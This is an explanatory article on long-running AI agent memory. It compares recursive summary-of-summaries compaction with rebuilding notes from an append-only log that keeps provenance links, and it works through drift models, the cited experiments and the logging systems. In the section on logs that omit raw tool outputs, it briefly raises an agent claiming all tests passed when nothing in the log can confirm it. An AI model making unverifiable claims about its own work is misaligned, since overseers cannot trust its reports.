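# Rebuilding AI agent memory from original records instead of from earlier summaries

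## How an agent's memory becomes a summary of summaries

An AI agent that works over many sessions usually keeps written notes, because its language model retains nothing from one call to the next. In most current systems, a model writes these notes by summarising what happened, then updates them by summarising again, with the previous notes as part of its input. A system that rebuilds memory from original records instead keeps a permanent log of what happened, and a model periodically writes new notes from that log without seeing the old ones. An error in the old notes therefore can't be copied into the new ones.

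### Agents, tokens and the context window

A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and produces another. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary, which the model handles as an integer. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools so that it can act over many steps or sessions.

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes that loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The program sends the model a user's request along with some instructions. The model either answers or asks for a tool call, such as listing the files in a directory. If it asks for a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the output to the end of the text it sent before, and sends all of it to the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message for the user instead of another tool call. When the user replies, the program sends the entire conversation again with the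 reply at the end.

The input keeps growing towards the limit of the context window, which is the most text, counted in tokens, that a model can read at once. (Bolin counts the model's output against the same limit.) A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and the output of each is added to the input. Windows have become large, and *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) gives 1,000,000 tokens for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the paper's example of a coding session with 800,000 tokens of history already fills most of that. The paper also describes what engineers call context rot, in which a model reasons less well as its input gets longer, so the usable window is often much smaller than the advertised one.

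In *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, Du (2026) imagines a debugging assistant without any memory. Every Monday it rediscovers the directory layout, rereads the same introductory file, and retries the exact fix that crashed the build on Friday. Even modest notes would prevent most of this. Such notes are made from the episode log, or primary record, which contains the messages, tool calls and results as they occurred. The program only appends to this log and never changes earlier entries. Anything a model or program makes from the log, such as a summary, a list of facts, a lesson or an index, is derived memory.

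### One rolling update

Suppose a coding agent has been at work since the morning. Its input begins with a summary of the morning, and the afternoon's messages and tool outputs follow in full. One update then runs like this:

1. Before each call, the program counts the tokens in the input and compares the count with a threshold. UK AISI's *Compaction*, a documentation page for the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software Inspect, puts the default at 90 per cent of the context window.
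2. Once the count gets there, the program asks a model to summarise what is in the input. That includes the summary of the morning. Inspect's standard instruction asks for the task, its current state, important discoveries, next steps and any context worth preserving.
3. The model writes a new summary that covers the morning and the afternoon together.
4. The program puts the new summary where the old one stood, and drops both the old summary and the afternoon's messages from the input.
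5. The agent carries on from there, and new messages pile up behind the new summary until the count reaches the threshold again.

Anthropic's *Compaction*, an earlier version of the company's documentation, describes much the same sequence for its automatic service, which drops every message before the summary from later requests. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, describes a similar process in Codex, where the model summarises the conversation, the program clears the context, and the summary becomes the first message in the cleared context.

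The old text leaves the model's input, but it often survives on disk. Inspect keeps the full message history and changes only what the model sees, and Tirmazi and colleagues note that agents often store the complete transcript of a session. Agents don't go back to it because rebuilding a summary from it is slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that generating a new 100,000-token summary from 800,000 tokens of history would take about 26 minutes of writing time and $13 at Claude Fable 5's prices. Their estimate assumes a new summary for every query, so it is a much weaker argument against rebuilding occasionally than against rebuilding constantly.

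Suppose the user mentions a fact in the first hour. At the first update, a model summarizes the user's words in a line. At the second, it has only that line to work from, and at the third, only the second version. By the end of the week, the fact has been rewritten once for every update since the user mentioned it, and only the first rewrite was based on the user's own words.

### Compaction within a task, consolidation across tasks

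The update above is an example of compaction, in which the program replaces the older part of a working context with a summary so that the agent can continue the same task. In consolidation, a model instead distils several episodes into lessons or facts for later tasks, perhaps months away. In Du's example, a user corrects an agent's date format on 5 January, 12 January and 1 February, and consolidation turns the three corrections into one general record that the user prefers the day before the month. Du adds that this rarely happens automatically, because most systems need an explicit prompt or a hand-written trigger, and that the results are hard to validate.

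The date example also shows what a general statement can hide. If all three corrections concerned documents for one British client, the preference belongs to the client and the rule is too broad. An agent could see this in the log but not in the consolidated line.

A model could avoid a chain of rewritings during consolidation by going back to the episodes each time it revises a lesson. But many memory systems let the agent edit its stored facts in place. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys designs in which adding, updating and deleting memory items are ordinary actions for the agent, and an update overwrites the old value. When the agent writes the new value from the old one and whatever has just happened, the stored fact goes through the same process as the rolling summary, only more slowly.

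Widely used coding agents normally build on earlier summaries when they compact their context. Tirmazi and colleagues list Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI, OpenCode, Goose and Cursor as agents that carry forward the compacted context instead of the full history and base each later compaction on the previous summary, though the details differ between products.

A program can shorten a conversation by rewriting text or by only removing some of it. Claude Code and OpenCode can shrink or clear bulky tool outputs before they summarise anything, and Inspect can trim old messages without summarising at all. Removal loses information, but what remains is still in its original words. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, an application can also keep the last few turns word for word and summarise only the older ones. Those turns may still be summarised later, since the same page points to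 a procedure for compacting again when a conversation that already starts with a summary has grown long.

It is less clear whether Codex still builds each summary on the last. Tibo reported in October 2025 that the team had made changes to avoid recursive summaries, after internal tests showed that performance fell as the number of compactions in a session rose. Yet Tirmazi and colleagues, who examined a 2026 version, still count Codex among the agents that summarize recursively. Both could be right, since a change can reduce the recursion without ending it. Outsiders can't easily check this for applications that use OpenAI's own compaction service. OpenAI's current guide describes a compaction item that carries earlier state into the next window in encrypted form, so nobody outside the company can read it to see what happened to a given fact. The guide adds that the new window may also retain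 some earlier items.

### An invented example: mild spicy food

Lam and colleagues use a small made-up example to show what repeated rewriting can do. No system produced the example's sentences in an experiment.

A user tells an agent, "I like mild spicy food." A later version of the agent's memory records that the user likes spicy food, and a version after that records that the user loves very spicy food. The agent then recommends wings made with ghost pepper, one of the hottest chillies.

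The first change drops the word "mild", and "likes spicy food" is a defensible shortening if space is tight. The second change makes the preference stronger than the user stated. The model's input for that change contains only "likes spicy food", so nothing in it contradicts the stronger wording. Even a careful reader would need the user's original sentence to catch the mistake. This growing difference between derived memory and what the episode log supports is called drift.

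The example doesn't show how often models exaggerate in this way rather than soften a statement or leave it out. Omission may well be more common. Du describes a hypothetical agent that handles 50 interactions a day. After a week, at least three rounds of summarising have compressed its 350-turn history. On the first day, someone told it never to call the production database directly. Du expects this instruction, which is important but appears only once, to survive the first round and vanish by about the third, after which the agent calls the database directly. Du says this mirrors reported problems with deployed chatbots and coding assistants, but cites no particular case.

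### Going back to the record

The alternative uses the log, which often exists anyway. The system keeps the episode log permanently and never edits it. Each statement in derived memory carries a provenance link, a stored reference to the log entries that support it, so that a person or a program can check "loves very spicy food" against what the user typed. At intervals, a model rebuilds the derived memory from the log without using the old summary as input. Du recommends at least the first part, an external store of raw records at full fidelity, for any agent that runs for more than a handful of sessions. Lam and colleagues go further and pair a changeable working memory with an unchangeable log, which the system periodically uses to correct the working memory. Their correction step still takes the existing memory as one of its inputs, whereas a strict rebuild leaves it out, so the old summary's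 "loves very spicy food" can't influence the new version.

### Rewrite depth in a case of five sessions

One way to compare the two arrangements is by rewrite depth, the number of times a model rewrote the material between the primary record and a remembered statement. A quotation from the log has depth zero, and a line in a summary made directly from the log has depth one.

Suppose a meal-planning assistant talks to its user once a week for five weeks, and a model updates its memory after each session. In a serial chain, the model writes each version of the memory from the one before it. Version 1 comes from the log of session 1, version 2 from version 1 plus the log of session 2, and so on up to version 5. In broadcast transmission, the model writes every version directly from the same original. Here the original is the full log, which grows each week, so the model writes version 5 from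 the logs of all five sessions without using version 4.

Suppose the user mentioned a preference for mildly spicy food in session 1 and a nut allergy in session 4. In the serial chain, by version 5 the food preference has been rewritten five times and the allergy twice. In the broadcast arrangement, each has been rewritten once.

| Session in which the fact came up | Depth in version 5, serial chain | Depth in version 5, broadcast |
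|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |

After *n* updates, a fact from session *k* has depth *n* − *k* + 1 in the serial chain. The average depth over all sessions is (*n* + 1)/2, which is 3 for five sessions and 50.5 for a hundred. With broadcast, the depth stays at 1 however long the agent runs, provided the model can read the relevant part of the log in one pass.

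Depth counts opportunities for change, not errors. A model may copy "allergic to nuts" unchanged through a hundred updates, or a single rewrite can introduce all the error at depth one. First-pass error, which is whatever a model loses or distorts the first time it summarises a record, affects both arrangements alike. Lam and colleagues offer a bound on how error grows with depth, but it rests on simplifying assumptions. Tirmazi and colleagues leave the question as an open problem.

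The broadcast arrangement also requires more reading. In the serial chain, the assistant reads each session's log once over the five weeks, for a total of five logs and four short summaries. If it writes every version from all the logs so far, it reads one log in the first week, two in the second, and so on, for a total of fifteen. If it kept its logs and rebuilt its memory only once, after session 5, it would read five.

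## Why error accumulates in a chain and less in a broadcast

The extra reading in a broadcast is worthwhile only if rewriting does damage that grows with depth. Three small models with invented rates show how that could happen. In the first, a fact disappears. In the second, it gradually becomes more typical, and in the third, it gains a small error at every step.

### Loss, bias and additive error

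Suppose each rewriting keeps a given fact with probability 0.95, and a dropped fact never comes back. After *n* rewritings the fact survives with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is 0.60 for ten and 0.08 for fifty. In a rebuild, a model rewrites the fact only once, so the probability is 0.95 however old the fact is.

Those figures are for the oldest fact. Newer facts are more likely to survive, and if an agent learns the same number of facts in each of fifty sessions, the chain keeps about 35 per cent of them overall. A rebuild has to fit all fifty sessions into the same space as the chain's last summary, so it may well keep less than 95 per cent. If all facts count equally, the rebuild is still better as long as it keeps more than about 35 per cent.

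The weakest assumption here is that every fact is equally likely to be lost. If half the facts are so prominent that every rewriting keeps them, and the other half survive each rewriting with probability 0.90, the first rewriting still keeps 95 per cent on average. But after fifty rewritings, just over half of the original facts remain instead of 8 per cent, because all the prominent ones survive and nearly all the others are gone. So the loss in one pass isn't enough to predict how much a long chain will keep.

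Bias compounds when each summary is rewritten from the previous one. Suppose that, on some scale, 0 is what the model would expect of a typical user and 10 is what this user said. If each rewrite moves the value 10 per cent of the way towards the expected one, 10 becomes 9 after one pass, 8.1 after two and about 1.2 after twenty. In general, *x*ₙ = *m* + (1 − *b*)ⁿ(*x*₀ − *m*), where *m* is the expected value and *b* is the share of the gap that each pass closes. The memory still has an entry about the preference, but the entry becomes less accurate with each pass. Every rebuild from the original records gives 9, so the error stays at one point.

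Suppose each rewriting adds an error of at most 0.01. After a hundred rewritings, the total error is at most 1.00. If the memory is reset every ten rewritings, the total is at most 0.10 plus any error the reset leaves.

| Rewritings | Chance that a fact survives | Value that started at 10 | Largest total of added error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.0 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 3.5 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.20 |
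| 50 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.50 |

Memory made straight from the log stays in the top row, provided a rebuild does no more damage than an ordinary rewriting.

### The bound in the SSGM framework

Lam and colleagues state the additive model as a theorem in their Stability and Safety-Governed Memory framework (SSGM), which pairs a changeable memory with an unchangeable log. They define drift with an embedding model, a program that turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Drift is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the lists for the memory and the truth, so it is 0 when the two lists point in the same direction.

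They assume that each summarising step adds at most ε of error. Without correction, drift after *T* steps is then at most *T* × ε. If the system reconciles the memory with the log every *N* steps, the bound falls to the order of *N* × ε. The proof splits the run into complete windows of *N* steps and a remainder of fewer than *N*. Reconciliation has already dealt with the complete windows, so only the remainder contributes fresh error, on top of whatever the last reconciliation missed. With 1,000 steps, an ε of 0.001 and reconciliation every 20 steps, the bound drops from 1.0 to 0.02 plus that residual. (A shorter interval lowers it further, but each reconciliation costs money and time.)

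Lam and colleagues' conclusion depends almost entirely on their assumption that the residual stays below a constant however long the agent has been running. A designer would want to know whether that holds. The log keeps growing, and a model may do worse at finding forty relevant lines among a million than among a thousand, in which case the residual would grow with *T* as well. In a strict rebuild, the residual is the first-pass error. If that error is 0.3, the bound in the example is 0.32, and reconciling more often would hardly change it.

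The theorem also compares two upper bounds, so an uncorrected memory may drift by less than *T* × ε. Errors can cancel, and in the bias model they level off. Drift on this measure can't exceed 2, so with an ε of 0.001 the uncorrected bound gives no information after 2,000 steps.

The bound also depends on what ε means. If ε is the increase in drift from the truth at each step, the total drift is the sum of those increases by definition. But ε could also mean the distance between one version of the memory and the next, which is easier to measure. Those distances can add up to less than the total drift, because cosine distance doesn't obey the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. For example, if an arrow turns 60 degrees and then another 60 degrees in the same direction, each turn is a cosine distance of 0.5, but the first and last positions are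 1.5 apart, which is more than the sum of 1. On this reading, drift could exceed the bound.

Lam and colleagues present the effect only as a hypothesis. They expect drift to level off in governed agents and grow roughly linearly in ungoverned ones over runs of more than 100 turns. They suggest testing this on LongMemEval, a benchmark for long-term memory, but did not run the test.

### Why a later summary can't recover a lost fact

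The loss model depends on a made-up rate. The data processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, supports part of the same argument without one. Suppose *Z* depends on *X* only through *Y*, as when a model writes a second summary *Z* from a first summary *Y* of the user's words *X*. Then

*I*(*X*; *Z*) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Y*).

Here *I*(*X*; *Y*) is the mutual information between *X* and *Y*, the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Suppose a user is equally likely to want mild, medium, hot or very hot food, which amounts to two bits of uncertainty. A summary that records only whether the user prefers the hotter half of the scale carries one bit. No rewriting of that summary can carry more than one bit about the user's choice, however capable the model is. The model may correctly guess "very hot", but only by chance.

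Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *ConCise*, apply the inequality to systems that answer a question through several rounds of searching and reasoning. Let *F* be the facts that such a system confirms in round 3, and let *S*₃, *S*₄ and *S*₅ be its running summaries after rounds 3, 4 and 5. If a model writes each summary only from the previous summary and the new documents, then, for a given question,

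*I*(*S*₅; *F*) ≤ *I*(*S*₄; *F*) ≤ *I*(*S*₃; *F*).

This holds only if later rounds don't find the same facts again. In an agent's memory, a lost fact can return whenever the user repeats a preference or the agent rereads a file. Yan and colleagues conclude that early facts decay as the chain gets longer, which is slightly too strong. The inequality is "less than or equal to", so facts can also survive intact, as they do when a model copies a line word for word.

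A chain and a rebuild both start from the log, so neither can carry more than the log does, and the inequality doesn't determine which keeps more. A careless rebuild may keep less than a careful chain. They differ in whether a loss is permanent. If version 3 of a chained memory drops a nut allergy and nobody mentions the allergy again, no later version can recover it. A rebuild could drop the allergy too, but the next rebuild could still find it in the log.

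ConCise avoids rewriting in another way. After each round, the model writes a short conclusion and the program adds it to a list that no later step edits. Every conclusion therefore stays at depth one, and the model doesn't have to reread the original documents. But mistakes also stay in the list. On a test question about which of two films had the director who died earlier, the model concluded in the first round that it couldn't tell, and it repeated this in later rounds. New evidence didn't change this conclusion and the final answer was wrong, although the same system had answered correctly when given the full history. A rebuild would at least have let the model reconsider the first round's documents alongside the later ones.

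Yan and colleagues tested the method with three models, two question sets and two search methods, for up to four rounds. It cut the input in the fourth round by 64.63 per cent on average. With IRCoT, which uses prompts to make a model alternate between searching and reasoning, accuracy rose by 9.45 and 7.29 percentage points on the two question sets. With Search-R1, which trains a model to decide when to search, it fell by about one point on each. Because the study compared the method with keeping the full text, these results don't measure how much a rewritten summary would have lost.

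Tirmazi and colleagues make an argument much like the inequality, without naming it. A later compaction can only discard more, so a single compaction is the best case, and if it can't preserve an answer, a series of them can't either.

Their main theorem concerns how much space that one compaction needs. In its setup, Alice has read the whole history and may send Bob a single message of limited length, and Bob then gets a question that Alice didn't know in advance. The length of the shortest message that lets Bob answer within a given error rate is called the one-way communication complexity of the problem. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this length equals the size of the smallest summary that would do the same job. For some questions, that summary is hardly shorter than the record. For example, an agent may have recorded which software packages a project uses, and the user may later ask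 whether any of them appears on some list of vulnerable packages. A summary that always lets the agent answer correctly needs about as much space as the record of the packages.

A rebuild faces the same limit, because it also produces a summary before anyone asks the question. Tirmazi and colleagues tested a single compaction. They put 15,000 web addresses into the context of Claude Opus 4.8 and ran Anthropic's compaction service on them, with an instruction saying that they would only ask whether an address was on the list. They then asked 200 such questions, half about addresses that were on the list. In three trials the error rates were 0.505, 0.535 and 0.555, no better than guessing. With the full list in the context, the error rate was 0.02.

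The test was harsh because the summaries came to about 14,000 bits, less than one bit per address. Still, a Bloom filter of that size (a compact data structure that stores a set approximately) would have been wrong on only about a third of the questions. All of this loss happened at depth one, so rebuilding the summary more often wouldn't have helped, but searching the original list would have.

### Telephone games with language models

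In a telephone game, each player passes on what the previous player said. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran this game with language models, starting from 20 human-written texts. In each chain, one model applied an instruction to a text, then to its own output, and so on for 50 steps. They used six models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, and three instructions: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it, or continue it. They ran five chains for each combination of model, instruction and text, or 1,800 in total, and measured the text's toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step.

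For most combinations, these properties changed significantly after the first step, so later rewritings had effects that the first did not. This happened less often when the instruction was to rephrase. Toxicity quickly fell to almost nothing, while texts became shorter with GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 8B and longer with GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral 8x7B. Testing only one step could also lead to choosing the wrong model. When the instruction was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but by the ninth step Llama's was much less toxic.

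Perez and colleagues then fitted a straight line that predicts a property at the end of a chain from its value at the start: end = *a* + *s* × start. If *s* lies between −1 and 1, and each new chain starts where the last one ended, the value gets ever closer to *a*/(1 − *s*), which they call an attractor with strength 1 − *s*. The bias model has the same form, except that *s* here covers 50 steps. If the pull were equal at every step, a strength of 0.5 over the whole chain would be about 1.4 per cent per step, which hardly anyone comparing two successive versions would notice. Every combination of model, instruction and property had an attractor in this sense, and looser instructions gave stronger ones. The language models tested are old by now, though, and a text can keep its tone and length while every date in it changes.

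Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) ran a similar experiment on factual accuracy in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*. They took 150 short documents from each of three collections (book summaries, film scripts and BBC news) and had a model translate each one from English into another language and back, 100 times. Another model split each English version into single claims and checked them against the original. The score is the share of claims that the original supports, so a text could score highly while leaving out a great deal.

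In one example, a lorry driver received a fine after slabs fell from his vehicle onto a passing car worth £50,000. In the version after ten translations into Thai and back, a bus had received a $50,000 fine after a rock came loose from it. After a hundred, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation after a collision with a large rock that caused an explosion. How quickly the facts were lost depended heavily on the language. For the news articles and Llama 3.1 8B, the average gradient of the score was −0.018 with Thai and −0.004 with French. Mistral 7B did worse with both languages.

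The most complicated chains translated text through four other languages and back to English in each round, with two models taking turns at random. Their score fell to 0.054 after ten rounds and 0.04 after a hundred. If it had kept falling by the same percentage in each round, it would have ended much closer to zero. Nearly all the damage came early, whereas Lam and colleagues expect error to grow roughly linearly. But when Mohamed and colleagues had models rephrase 30 news articles instead of translating them, which is closer to what happens to an agent's notes, the loss was steadier and hadn't clearly levelled off after 100 rounds.

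Errors don't always keep accumulating in a chain. Mohamed and colleagues also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. With the temperature close to zero, translation through French lost a little accuracy in the first two rounds and then stabilised. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also helped. A rolling summary is less likely to stabilise, because each update adds new material and existing material has to be cut or condensed to fit it. The models tested were also small by today's standards, with seven to nine billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), which is another reason to treat the results with caution.

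*The PIMMUR Principles* (2026), a critique of research that uses groups of language models to simulate societies, reran an earlier telephone game with 15 agents, in which Liu and colleagues had told each agent to pass on the message "as accurately as possible". Without those words, the message drifted from the original significantly faster, so the instruction had hidden some of the distortion that the models produce when they aren't asked to be accurate.

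*The PIMMUR Principles* also reports no statistically significant difference between the agents without an instruction and a third group told to be as inaccurate as possible. This is weak evidence that the two groups behaved alike, because the test came close to finding a difference (*p* = 0.079). The accuracy instruction spoils the experiment as a simulation of human gossip, but it is a simple precaution for someone building an agent's memory, so the version of the game that includes it is the relevant one for them. The message still changed in that version, but more slowly.

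### Convergence on what the reader expects

Psychologists studied chains like these long before language models existed. Perez and colleagues trace the design to Frederic Bartlett's *Remembering* (1932), which describes a method called serial reproduction. One person read a story and later wrote it down from memory, the next person read that version and did the same, and so on. The stories usually got shorter and more conventional. Details that were strange to the readers dropped out or changed into something familiar.

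Griffiths and Kalish (2007) showed mathematically where such a chain ends up, in a study of how languages change as each generation learns from the last. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each starts with a prior, the probability it gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. It updates these probabilities using data from the previous learner, picks a hypothesis at random according to them, and produces data for the next learner. Over many generations, the probability that a learner picks a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever the first learner believed.

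Let *P*(*h*) be the prior probability of hypothesis *h*, and suppose that one generation's hypotheses follow the prior. The data *d* that they produce then have the probabilities *P*(*d*) that the next learner expects. The chance that this learner picks *h* is the sum over all possible data of *P*(*h* | *d*) × *P*(*d*), which is *P*(*h*) again. So once a chain matches the prior, it continues to match it. If every hypothesis has some chance of leading to every other, the chain also converges to the prior from any starting point.

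Suppose a user likes mild food, but the model's prior is that 20 per cent of such users want it mild and 80 per cent want it hot. Each note states the preference correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the next reader combines the note with the prior. The chance that the memory still has "mild" is 0.63 after one pass, 0.23 after five and 0.20 after ten. By then, the memory depends almost entirely on the prior. A rebuild starts from the user's words each time, so its chance stays at 0.63.

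Language models aren't ideal Bayesian learners, and Perez and colleagues define attractors as fixed points partly to avoid assuming that a language model has priors the way a person does. In Griffiths and Kalish's account, each learner also gets all its evidence from the previous learner. An agent whose user keeps ordering mild curries gets fresh evidence with each order, which can correct errors in its memory. Their result therefore applies best to facts that come up only once.

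### What rebuilding leaves unchanged

A broadcast stops bias from compounding, but the bias of a single pass remains. In the bias model, ten separate rebuilds all give 9 when the right value is 10, so their average is also 9.

Majority votes have the same weakness. In the example with the mild food, each rebuild is right 63 per cent of the time, so a vote among several rebuilds does better than one alone if their errors are independent. But if the model's expectation is so strong that each rebuild is right only 40 per cent of the time, a majority of eleven independent rebuilds is right only about 25 per cent of the time. Adding more rebuilds then makes the vote more likely to be wrong, even though it looks more reliable.

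Agreement among rebuilds by one model shows that the model is consistent, but not that it is accurate. *The PIMMUR Principles* raises a related concern that when all the agents in a simulated society are copies of one model, their consensus may reflect that model's bias. A rebuild by a different model is a better check, since Perez and colleagues found that the position of the attractor varied between models. But two models can share a bias, and if they disagree, that doesn't show which one is right. To find out, someone has to compare the remembered statement with the log entries behind it.

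## The permanent log and the links back to it

A system can compare a remembered statement with its source only if it has an unaltered log and a link from the statement to the right entries. An ordinary chat transcript is a start, but it often lacks details that matter later, such as a tool's full output or the version of the prompt that produced a summary.

### What one entry holds

This invented extract shows what a fuller log might look like for the meal-planning assistant:

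| No. | Time (3 March) | Author | Content | Model and prompt version | Follows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 18:02:10 | User | "I like mild spicy food." | – | – |
| 102 | 18:02:14 | Agent | Tool call: search recipes for "mild curry" | Model A, prompt 7 | 101 |
| 103 | 18:02:15 | Recipe search | Tool result: three recipes, in full | – | 102 |
| 104 | 18:02:21 | Agent | "How about a korma?" | Model A, prompt 7 | 103 |
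| 105 | 18:30:00 | Memory writer | Summary: "Likes mild spicy food." | Model B, prompt 3 | 101–104 |

The sequence number fixes the order even when two entries have the same time. The author matters because a user's statement about their own allergy is better evidence than a model's guess about it. The log keeps the full tool result because the same search might return different recipes in June. If someone discovers that prompt 3 tends to drop words like "mild", they can use the version column to find every summary that a model wrote with that prompt.

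Existing systems keep similar fields. *The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source program for running agents. Each of its log entries has an identifier, a type, an author, a time, the content and a pointer to the entry that caused it. For a model call, the log also holds the model's name, its settings and a hash of the request, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the text changes. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (Wang, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes a toolkit for coding agents. Its log includes the standing instructions and tool descriptions, as well as messages, tool calls and results.

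Some logs leave out much of the original record. *ESAA-Conversational* (dos Santos Filho, 2026) describes a tool that collects conversations from Codex, Grok and Claude Code into one log, so that one agent can take over from another. The tool records the visible messages but not the raw tool outputs. A memory rebuilt from this log could include an agent's claim that all tests passed, and nothing in the log would show whether they did.

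### Why programs only append

Suppose the user writes on 10 March that they had meant another dish, and that they like very hot food after all. The program adds this as a new entry that refers to entry 101, and leaves entry 101 unchanged. Anyone can still find out why the agent suggested a korma on 3 March, and older links still lead to the words the summary was based on. If the agent could edit the log, it could copy a mistake from its notes into the only record people could use to catch it.

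Appending is also fast. Wang and colleagues measured the delay in OpenHands with real data from 433 coding conversations, which contained 39,870 events. Saving one event took a median of 0.20 milliseconds. Reading back a whole conversation and restoring its state took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, and 18.9 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. Recovering that conversation after a crash, which also requires searching for tool calls without results, took 32.1 milliseconds. The paper's text gives a figure under 20 milliseconds for recovery, but that fits only the reading and restoring. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds, so these delays aren't noticeable. But 358 events is a short history for an agent that runs for months. At the same rate, restoring a million events would take nearly a minute.

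The append-only rule usually applies only to the program itself, so someone with access to the file can still change it. Dos Santos Filho acknowledges that his tool has no safeguard against this. One safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the previous entry, so an altered entry no longer matches the hash stored in the next one. A hash chain can reveal later tampering, but not that an entry was false from the start.

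### Files that the log only points to

Coding agents often read files that are too large to copy into a log. Ehrlich and Blackman (2026) point out in *LCM* that log files and datasets can reach tens of gigabytes. The memory system they describe, Lossless Context Management, by default leaves any file above 25,000 tokens on the disk and records its path, an identifier, and a short description of its contents.

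A file path leads to the file's current contents. If an agent reads a large configuration file on Monday and a colleague edits it on Tuesday, a rebuild on Wednesday that follows the saved path would read the edited version, and an accurate summary from Monday would look wrong. Recording a hash of the file next to its path would reveal the change but wouldn't recover the old text. To recover it, the system needs a copy of each version the agent read, or a version control system that already keeps them.

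### Event sourcing

Software engineers have long used logs like this outside AI. In *Event Sourcing*, Fowler (2005) describes programs that record every change as an event and compute the current state from the list of events. His example program tracks ships through three events: the *King Roy* leaves San Francisco, the *Prince Trevor* arrives in Los Angeles, and the *King Roy* arrives in Hong Kong. An ordinary tracker stores only where each ship is now. According to Microsoft's *Event Sourcing Pattern*, a system that only updates current values loses its history unless it keeps a separate record of operations. Fowler's program can delete its table of positions and recompute it from the three events. It can also stop partway through the list to find where the ships were on an earlier date.

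If an event is wrong, the program can substitute the right one and recompute everything after it. If the code is wrong, a programmer can fix it and run the old events through the new version. Rebuilding an agent's memory with a better prompt is much like this, except that ordinary code always computes the same result from the same events, whereas a model may write a different summary each time.

Fowler discusses a related problem with information from outside the program. Suppose an event on 5 December depends on that day's exchange rate. If the program reprocesses the event on 20 December and looks up the rate again, it gets the wrong one. One of his solutions is to store each response from an outside source and reuse it whenever the program reprocesses the event.

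### Replay restores old errors, and a rebuild may not

ActiveGraph treats the language model as one of these outside sources. The first time the program makes a request to the model, it stores the response under a hash of the full request. During a replay, the program repeats its steps, and if a request's hash matches a stored one, it uses the stored response instead of calling the model. In Nakajima's demonstration, agents research three companies in a run with 671 events, 103 model calls and 48 tool calls. Two runs that used only recorded responses produced byte-identical logs.

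Replay therefore restores the old summary exactly. If version 3 of a memory contained "loves very spicy food", it will contain those words again. This is useful after a crash, or for finding out why the agent recommended a very spicy dish, but it doesn't correct any mistakes in the summary. A rebuild calls the model again with the original messages, so the new summary may have the preference right, but it may also contain a new mistake.

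The same stored responses can interfere with a rebuild. If a program asks the same model to summarise the same entries with the same prompt, the hash matches and the program gets the old summary back. To get a new one, a designer has to bypass the stored response or change the request. ActiveGraph makes new calls by default where someone has edited the prompt, but a rebuild also requires leaving the previous summary out of each request. Otherwise, rerunning fifty updates with a better prompt produces another chain of fifty rewritings.

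Summaries in the log can cause the same problem. OpenHands keeps the full log, records each summary in it as an event, and uses these events to work out what the model should see. This is right for a replay, but when rebuilding memory, the program has to leave those events out (entry 105 in the extract above), or the old summary becomes a source for the new one.

ActiveGraph can also branch a run at any event and continue with different settings. If a 200-step run branches at step 150, only the steps from 150 onwards need new model calls. Researchers could use this to test a rebuilt memory without repeating the earlier calls, by branching just before the agent used the old memory, substituting the new one and comparing what the agent does. Nakajima reports no such test, and no measurements of how well agents perform with ActiveGraph.

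### Snapshots of the whole memory

Replaying a long log takes time, so some systems also save copies of the state. *ChronoMem* (Su, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds an event to the log at every memory write and saves a snapshot of the entire memory. A user can ask in ordinary words to undo something, and the system searches short descriptions of the snapshots for the right one.

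Finding the right version to roll back to is hard. On LoCoMo, a set of long conversations with questions about them, the program's first choice was correct only 20.5 per cent of the time. On a second benchmark, the figure is 33.4 per cent in the paper's table but 39.4 per cent in its text. A rollback also discards all later versions, so a wrong choice could remove good memories until someone reconstructs them from the event log.

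The experiments support removing unwanted text from the model's input instead of telling the model to ignore it. Su and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the full LoCoMo history and told it to answer as if the later part had never happened. It scored 19.3 per cent on F1, a measure of word overlap with the correct answer. When ChronoMem restored an old snapshot, the same model scored 36.1 per cent, even though the snapshot was often the wrong one. Part of the gain may come from shorter input. Larger models may follow an instruction to ignore text better, but a strict rebuild doesn't need that instruction because it removes the text.

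A snapshot is still a copy of derived memory, including any errors it had at the time. Restoring a snapshot from before an error removes the error, but also everything the agent learned after that snapshot.

### Lossless Context Management

LCM, which Ehrlich and Blackman built for their company's coding agent, Volt, keeps the originals and the summaries in separate places. It works as follows:

1. The program saves every message and tool result word for word in a database, which they call the immutable store.
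2. The model's input contains recent messages in full and summaries of older ones.
3. When the input passes a first limit, a model summarises older messages in the background, and the program swaps in the summary between turns. At a second, higher limit, the agent has to wait for this.
4. If the summary is longer than the text it should replace, the program asks for bullet points at half the target length. If those are too long as well, it cuts the original to 512 tokens without using a model.
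5. The program adds the identifiers of the summarised messages next to the summary.

In LCM, ordinary code adds the message identifiers, whereas a model copying them could omit one or make one up. The link therefore reliably shows which messages went into a summary, but not which of them supports a particular sentence. If a summary covers 200 messages, a person checking one line may have to search through all of them.

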